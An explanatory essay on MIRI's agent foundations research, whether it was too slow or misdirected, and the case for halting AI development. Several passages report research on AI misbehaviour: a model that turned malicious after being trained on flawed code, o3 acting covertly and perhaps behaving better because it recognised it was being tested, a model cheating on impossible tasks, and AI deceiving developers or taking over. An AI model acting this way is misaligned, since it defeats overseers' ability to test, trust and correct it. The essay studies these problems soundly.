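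For many of the cases he considers, Bostrom recommends moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before using it fully, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The pause would let researchers study the actual system while making it safer. But it would be too short for 25 years of serial research, and it relies on developers being able to stop when they have the most to gain by continuing.

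Supporters of enhancement also think that more capable people could bring about some of the benefits that a delay would postpone, without AGI. Benson-Tilsen suggests that a believable plan for this would weaken the main justification for building AGI, although he doubts that the effect would be large.

### Halts that leak and years that go to waste

Any real halt would be imperfect. Benson-Tilsen expects that governments could ban some kinds of AGI research but probably not all of it. Suppose a 20-year halt cuts the yearly chance of AGI by three quarters. AGI is then as likely to arrive during those 20 years as during five ordinary ones, and the chance of finishing 25 years of work first is 46%, compared with 68% under a complete halt. This is still three times the chance without a halt, so an imperfect agreement could be well worth having.

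A short pause can backfire more easily than a long one. Bostrom warns that badly designed pauses could do more harm than good. For example, companies could keep buying chips during the pause and then develop AI faster once it ends. In the example with 25 years of work, a two-year pause would achieve nothing if it left the yearly chance of AGI 9% higher from then on. If it left the yearly chance 20% higher, the theory would have a 12% chance of finishing first, compared with 15% without a pause. A 20-year halt would do harm in this way only if the yearly chance afterwards were more than five times as high.

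The calculations also assume that theorists work as well during a halt as they would without one. They might do better, since they would no longer feel pressure to produce something useful within a few years. But alarm about AI attracts much of the money and talent in alignment, and both could move elsewhere once the danger seemed under control. If research went at half speed during a 20-year halt, only ten of the 25 years of work would be done by the end, and the chance of success would be 31%.

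Research also has to continue while others campaign for the halt. Lisa Thiergart, who was on MIRI's staff, disagreed with its change of direction in a note to the 2024 update. She accepted that MIRI could help with policy in the short term, but thought research was its greater strength over the longer term. She wanted it to draw on its experience in agent foundations and add more experimental work, partly because governments would need technical standards for any regulation.

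Benson-Tilsen asks what a pause would be for if nobody has a plan for ending the danger, and compares such a pause to bailing water out of a leaking boat without patching the hull. Theorists could work hard throughout a halt and still waste it if the problem were too hard for them, and he thinks it may well be. He regrets spending the past decade on alignment instead of human enhancement.

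## Was the research program too slow, or was it wrong?

MIRI has given up on two research programs, and people often confuse them. In 2020, Nate Soares wrote that the research directions MIRI began in 2017 had largely failed. The other program, agent foundations, continued for another three and a half years, until MIRI closed the team in 2024 because MIRI's leaders expected the results to come too late. They did not claim to have found a mistake in the research, though many critics think there is one.

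### What MIRI gave up

Under the 2017 directions, MIRI tried to build an alternative to gradient descent, which nearly all modern AI relies on. Gradient descent adjusts the numbers inside a neural network little by little until its output improves. MIRI thought in 2018 that a system made this way would be too opaque to align in practice. Its researchers hoped to find a method that would be just as broadly useful but transparent from the start, and they wrote software to test their ideas. They reported that "none of us expect this research to die soon."

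Two years later, Soares and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in the project to keep it as their main work. Soares didn't know whether the team had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard, or the underlying theory was flawed, according to MIRI (2020). He did say they had been moving too slowly for the time they thought was left. He still had some hope for the theory, and a few staff members stayed on to try to rescue it.

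This failure affects agent foundations too. MIRI had described the two programs as closely related, and thought anyone who wasn't excited by logical induction probably wouldn't be excited by the new work either. The 2017 directions were also the most direct way to use the theory, since engineers could have built AI on foundations that the theorists understood. Without them, researchers have to find a useful way to apply the theory to neural networks or wait until people build AI differently.

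In June 2024, MIRI (2024) announced that the agent foundations team, which included Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month. Soares and Yudkowsky had sponsored the team, but AI was advancing quickly and they had become increasingly pessimistic about "this type of work yielding significant results within the relevant timeframes". MIRI called some of the team's work "stellar" and had considered changing the team's focus or hosting it as an independent group with its own funding.

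One reader asked why MIRI, which wanted a pause in AI development, would stop supporting research that the pause was supposed to make time for. A person answering for MIRI said its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations in particular to keep supporting it, but that he or she personally thought the world was better off with the research. MIRI still sponsored some other alignment research, so its leaders were judging agent foundations slightly more harshly than if they had only thought that all alignment research takes too long.

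In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski (2024) wrote more bluntly that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. Several people inside and outside MIRI advised him to continue roughly the same research, and he mostly has. He thinks MIRI's secrecy slowed its research significantly because people who work in private get less feedback, though some of his former colleagues disagree. If Demski is right, part of the delay came from a policy MIRI could have changed, rather than from how much of the research had to be done in sequence.

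Speaking personally in 2025, a MIRI employee considered the team a clear success for its time. The employee thought it had produced a lot of good research and that many of its ideas had become basic to how people in AI discuss agency.

### Four verdicts

People have drawn at least four conclusions about the program, which lead to different expectations.

| Verdict | What it means | What it predicts |
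|---|---|---|
| Too slow | The questions were right, but answering them takes decades more | Results keep building on one another and eventually become useful |
| Wrong object | Theories of ideal agents do not describe trained neural networks | The theory grows, but people who work on real AI systems find little use for it |
| Unnecessary | Developers can align AI through experiments, without such a theory | Methods that work on weaker systems keep working on much stronger ones |
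| Too hard for us | People cannot solve alignment at their present cognitive ability | Capable people try many approaches and get stuck, however long they have |

### Do ideal agents resemble neural networks?

In 2017, the head of Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety work published an assessment of MIRI's research on highly reliable agent design, the part of agent foundations that tried to describe good reasoning and decision-making completely and from first principles. He thought there was about a 20% chance that a mature theory of this kind would significantly help developers build aligned AI if people did little other alignment research. Once he took other approaches into account, he put the chance at about 10%.

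He could find no case in which a complete description of this kind had helped anyone fix or design a real AI system. The best-known example is AIXI, a mathematical agent that considers every computable explanation of what it observes and would need unlimited computing power to run. Two accomplished machine learning researchers told him that AIXI had inspired their work, but he considered inspiration a much weaker benefit than MIRI was promising.

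Much of his remaining hope depended on advanced AI not resembling the machine learning of 2017. Suppose, with invented figures, that he thought a resemblance was 75% likely, and gave the theory a 4% chance of helping if there was one and a 28% chance if there wasn't. His overall estimate would be 10%. Most progress since 2017 has come from larger neural networks, and someone who became sure of the resemblance would lower that estimate to 4%.

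Soares replied that small mistakes early in a design can be very hard to undo. His example was the programming language C. Its designers chose in the early 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of recording its length, and the choice still causes security flaws. He compared the theory MIRI wanted to the work of Alan Turing, Claude Shannon and Thomas Bayes, which helps engineers choose tools and judge whether they are making progress. He thought most design flaws were less likely to cause a catastrophe than to produce an AI that didn't work, or one that its developers could see was misaligned but couldn't fix in any reasonable time.

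Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, made a more philosophical objection in 2018. Physicists can define momentum with a short equation, but no biologist can do the same for evolutionary fitness, because an organism's fitness depends on nearly everything about it and its surroundings. Ngo suspected that intelligence was more like fitness, and he called the view that it is more like momentum "realism about rationality".

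In the discussion that followed, somebody defended simple theories by arguing that astronomers who insisted on circular orbits were wrong, but closer to the truth than anyone who expected no rule at all. Ngo answered that planets are unusually easy to describe, and that sociologists who want to know what makes people happy would learn more from experiments than from elegant equations. A critic quotes this exchange in a reply to Alex Altair's *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science* (2025).

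Ngo has since changed his mind and says he now accepts something very close to the view he criticised. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he describes the principles of agency as "scale-free", meaning that what people learn about agency from economics, sociology and politics can help with technical alignment, and vice versa. His new view is more favourable to general theories of agency, but it also means theorists would have to explain a lot of evidence.

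Even if intelligence has simple laws, they may apply only to extremely intelligent systems. Soares himself expects the first minds that people build to be "a terrible spaghetti-code mess" without a clearly separate goal. The critic who replied to Altair asks why a theory of tidy agents would apply to such a mind. Perhaps the mind will resolve its inner conflicts over time, and the theory describes what it will become. But Soares also thinks the result depends on the details of how it resolves them. If so, developers would need to understand the mind before that process finishes.

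Some evidence suggests that general theorems can apply to trained systems. Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved in 2025 that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals, including ones that take many steps, must have learned a model of its environment. They also showed how to recover that model from the agent's choices. The proof doesn't depend on how the agent was built, so it covers neural networks. However, it assumes that the agent can observe its whole environment, and it concerns only what the agent knows about the world. A similar theorem about an agent's goals would be much more useful for alignment.

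MIRI would not accept that the success of neural networks weakens its warnings. The employee who defended the team argued that the type of AI had never been decisive for Yudkowsky. On this account, alignment would be hard even in a machine designed piece by piece, and it is harder in one grown through training. This argument may be right about the danger, but it doesn't make a theory of ideal agents any easier to apply.

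### Can experiments replace the theory?

Someone can accept that the theory would do everything MIRI hoped and still think people can get by without it. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), Paul Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try. But unlike Yudkowsky, he thinks they can learn something about alignment from experiments before then.

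Yudkowsky expects that an AI might learn to deceive its developers by appearing aligned, which would also hide its other faults. Christiano thinks researchers can study deception in advance. If they solve it, they can go on to study the other problems, but without a solution they will fail regardless of what those problems are.

Christiano worries that companies may push ahead before researchers have learned enough, because they can build valuable AI products without solving alignment. He thinks this makes the problem much harder for institutions, but not so much harder for science. He also wrote in 2022 that no existing plan for alignment was very likely to work without a lot of revision.

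Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope went further in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, which put the chance of an AI takeover at about 1%. They pointed out that developers can inspect and change every number in a neural network and test it as often as they like. Parents and governments have far cruder ways to influence people, and these usually work well enough. MIRI could reply that developers can read these billions of numbers without knowing what they mean. But Belrose and Pope's argument can hold without that knowledge, as long as training reliably produces good behaviour.

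Recent experiments give some support to each side. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write computer code with hidden security flaws. To the researchers' surprise, the model then began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Within months, OpenAI had found a pattern inside its models that drove this behaviour, and a few hundred harmless training examples were enough to reverse it. So developers could not predict what a small amount of training would do, but they could find out what had gone wrong and correct it without a theory of agents.

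A second result from 2025 is harder to interpret. OpenAI worked with Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, to train its o3 model not to act covertly. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also showed more signs of realising it was being tested, and the researchers could not rule out that this explained part of the improvement.

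Research from 2026 also supports both sides. The AI agents in Chen and colleagues' study reduced all ten faults they were given, but Bowkis and colleagues reported that a recent model often tried to cheat on impossible tasks. These results show that Christiano was right to expect useful lessons from experiments, but not that the lessons will carry over to superintelligence. The gap would be far larger than the one between Chen and colleagues' small models and somewhat larger ones, and a system that can tell when it is being tested might behave differently when it isn't.

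The size of the jump depends partly on how AI develops. According to *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, the two camps differ mainly over how hard it would be to stop at an AI that can do research on its own but is not yet much more competent than people. If developers can stay at that stage for years, they can test their methods on systems fairly close to the dangerous ones. Otherwise, they will be applying those methods to a superintelligence after testing them on much weaker systems.

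### Is alignment too hard for present-day people?

If the program was only too slow, a long enough halt to AI development would let researchers finish. Soares and Yudkowsky would go further and leave alignment to people with enhanced cognitive abilities. If they are right, present-day researchers might achieve very little even with another fifty years.

Yudkowsky wrote in late 2021 that he saw no way out "through hard work alone", and that people could only prepare for some miracle that his picture of the world did not allow for. Not all his colleagues agree. In the discussion of MIRI's 2024 update, someone answering for the institute said that other staff were much more optimistic than Soares. The same person wasn't aware of Soares ever saying flatly that alignment was extremely difficult.

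Christiano thinks Yudkowsky relies too heavily on his own experience. Society has put very little effort into alignment, and Christiano doubts that MIRI could make significant progress on most of the problems that established fields routinely solve. He gives the example of corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it. MIRI failed to find a coherent formula for it, but he thinks this is weak evidence that no formula exists.

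We can put this argument into numbers. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that alignment is too hard for present-day people, and that a group of MIRI's size would fail 90% of the time even if it weren't. When the group fails, the chance that alignment is too hard rises only to

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 53%.

If such a group would fail only 30% of the time on a problem that people could solve, its failure would raise the chance that people can't solve the problem to 77%. Yudkowsky's pessimism therefore makes more sense to someone who thinks very highly of MIRI's researchers.

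Christiano's argument means that anyone who thinks alignment is too hard for people today needs evidence other than MIRI's failures, such as an account of which mental abilities the work requires and why people lack them. The argument doesn't show that alignment is easy. Christiano thinks we mostly don't know how hard it is, and that it may well be very hard.

MIRI's supporters accept that events could prove them wrong. One reader of the 2024 update wrote that if real progress turned out not to be very hard, people should trust MIRI less on other subjects too, and the person answering for MIRI agreed. Another reader worried that most people couldn't tell real progress from fake.

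### Who still works on agent foundations?

The field continued after MIRI's team closed. Demski's main project is to find out when an agent that can modify itself will keep the properties that make it safe. He calls this tiling, because each new version repeats part of the pattern of the last. The hard part is that the agent has to decide whether to trust a successor that may be smarter than itself and whose behaviour it can't predict in detail. Demski also wants to know when people can justifiably trust an AI, which is the same problem with a human in place of the original agent. This work is close to the question of stable goals that worried Yudkowsky in 2013.

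Garrabrant and colleagues published a theory of factored space models in December 2024. The usual diagrams of cause and effect work badly when one quantity is completely determined by others, as the temperature of a gas is determined by its molecules. Their theory handles such cases and lets people reason about causes at more than one level of description. An agent like Emmy might need to reason this way, since she is both a collection of cells and someone who makes decisions.

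Altair works at Dovetail, a small group that aims to make powerful AI safer through "foundational mathematics research", according to *Agent Foundations: Paradigmatizing in Math and Science*. John Wentworth and Vanessa Kosoy also continue to work on their own approaches. In November 2025, Alexander Meulemans and colleagues at Google published a theory of agents that predict their own actions as part of the world they live in, which is a version of Emmy's problem.

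The field has little money and no central organisation. Supporters set up a network called AFFINE to raise funds for several former MIRI researchers, but it raised little. Ngo had some hope for Resolution, an organisation that aims to solve alignment, but has become more doubtful that it will be a good place for open-ended thinking.

Researchers, including some with no connection to MIRI, have produced new theory since 2024, but developers still cannot use any of it to align an AI system. One would expect this whether the program was on the right track but slow or was studying the wrong thing.

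### Telling slow from wrong

One sign of a healthy program is that its results build on one another. Logical induction led to progress on how an agent can trust its future self. Demski thinks it also pointed to an important change of perspective, which he wrote about in 2020. That year Garrabrant developed Cartesian frames, a way to describe an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and its environment. Kosoy and Alex Appel worked on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning for an agent whose hypotheses may not include the true one. Both continue the study of agents like Emmy.

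Soares also reported in 2018 that he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of the tiling problem while working on something else. He promised a paper soon, "or, at least, eventually".

This record is evidence that the researchers were not completely stuck. It can't show that they were studying the right thing, because mathematicians can prove a long chain of theorems about agents that nobody will ever build.

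A more informative test is whether outsiders use the work. MIRI has suggested something similar. It described its aim as "deconfusion", which means reaching the point where people can think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. Its example was infinity, which baffled the best mathematicians of 1700 but which students now learn to handle. MIRI argued that scientific fields grow quickly once someone has made an intuition precise enough to pass on. If MIRI's own concepts have become that clear, other people should be able to learn and use them.

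The evidence is mixed. Before the 2017 assessment, Open Philanthropy asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student to help review five MIRI papers. The reviews suggested that the work had little potential to reduce risks from AI compared with other technical research, although reviewers found some of it novel and impressive. Outside researchers were more interested in MIRI's questions about value specification and error tolerance than in its mathematics, and a group at the University of California, Berkeley, began publishing on those two topics. MIRI had rated its own progress lowest in both.

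Outsiders can overlook good work. The head of Open Philanthropy's safety research was fairly sure that MIRI's decision theory was a major step forward for philosophy, yet few professional philosophers had taken it up. MIRI also kept much of its later research private, so outsiders could not have used it.

A lack of applications would also take a long time to become strong evidence that the program is wrong. Suppose someone thinks the program is equally likely to be right but slow or to be studying the wrong thing. They think a right program has a 30% chance of producing something useful to AI developers in any decade, and a wrong one 5%. After a decade with no applications, the chance that the program is right falls from 50% to 42%. After three decades it is still 29%. If superintelligence is only a decade or two away, nobody will have time to settle the question this way.

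### Could the program have failed a test?

Altair finds it hard to imagine an experiment that would help his research. Powerful agents don't exist yet and would be too dangerous to build for an experiment, and he doesn't think existing models show the behaviour that interests him. He compares his work to the theory of computation, much of which Turing worked out in 1936, before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer. Altair thinks researchers already have enough information about agents but don't understand it well enough.

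His critic objects that he could test his ideas on people and existing AI systems, which both sometimes behave like agents. If a theory explains nothing about either, the critic sees no reason to trust it about AGI. The theory of computation may also be an unusually neat example, since we remember only the mathematics that turned out to be useful. The most serious problem is that a researcher who never needs an experiment has no way to discover that a theory is about the wrong thing.

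Another reader answered with a list of ideas that came largely from thinking, including Einstein's thought experiments, information theory and Turing machines. The critic replied that scientists had then tested and corrected such ideas against the world. The reader is right that people can form good concepts without experiments, but the critic is right that forming a concept doesn't show whether it applies to real AI. Turing's theory became important to engineers because people could build machines that behaved as he described.

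Whether anything could refute the program also depends on what its supporters claim for it. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path to Artificial Intelligence Safety*, distinguish four arguments for the program. The work might help incidentally, clear up confusion, provide an exact specification for a safe AI, or let people predict what AI systems will do.

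Predictions are the easiest of these to test. A theorem about agents could imply that a certain structure exists inside a trained network, and researchers could look for that structure. An exact specification fails if nobody can build a useful AI that meets it, and the trouble with the 2017 directions is some evidence that nobody can.

It is much harder to show that a program has failed to reduce confusion. MIRI admitted in 2018 that people had to judge its progress mostly by abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations. The researchers themselves were best placed to make this judgement.

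Still, MIRI's leaders were willing to question the program. Soares had given MIRI's approach five years to produce serious progress, and logical induction met that test early. But the test measured only progress, and a program can make steady progress on something irrelevant. In 2020 he gave up on research that he had expected to last, but couldn't say which of three causes was to blame. In 2024 he and Yudkowsky lost hope because of the deadline. Both programs ended without a test of whether they were too slow or mistaken.

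### Which verdicts can be true together?

If alignment is too hard for present-day people, the program was also too slow, since no realistic amount of time would have been enough. But the program could have been too slow even if alignment isn't too hard, because a theory within reach of ordinary researchers could still take them 40 years.

A single piece of research can't be both on the right track and studying the wrong thing, but a program can include research of both kinds. Logical induction might be a step toward understanding how minds reason, while some of the decision theory turns out to be irrelevant to neural networks. Alignment could also need a theory quite different from MIRI's, perhaps one that starts from how training shapes a network, and that theory could be slow to develop too.

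Whether the theory is needed is largely a separate matter. MIRI's questions could be good ones that take decades to answer, and developers could still manage without the answers. But if experiments are enough to align superintelligence, then people today can align it, and Soares and Yudkowsky are wrong about what humans can do. They could be right only that the theory is beyond us.

In 2017, the head of Open Philanthropy's safety research thought that MIRI's theory probably described the wrong kind of system and that other methods would probably make it unnecessary. He still wanted somebody to fund the work, because few others would pay for it and he thought a 10% chance that it mattered was enough to justify a team of about MIRI's size.
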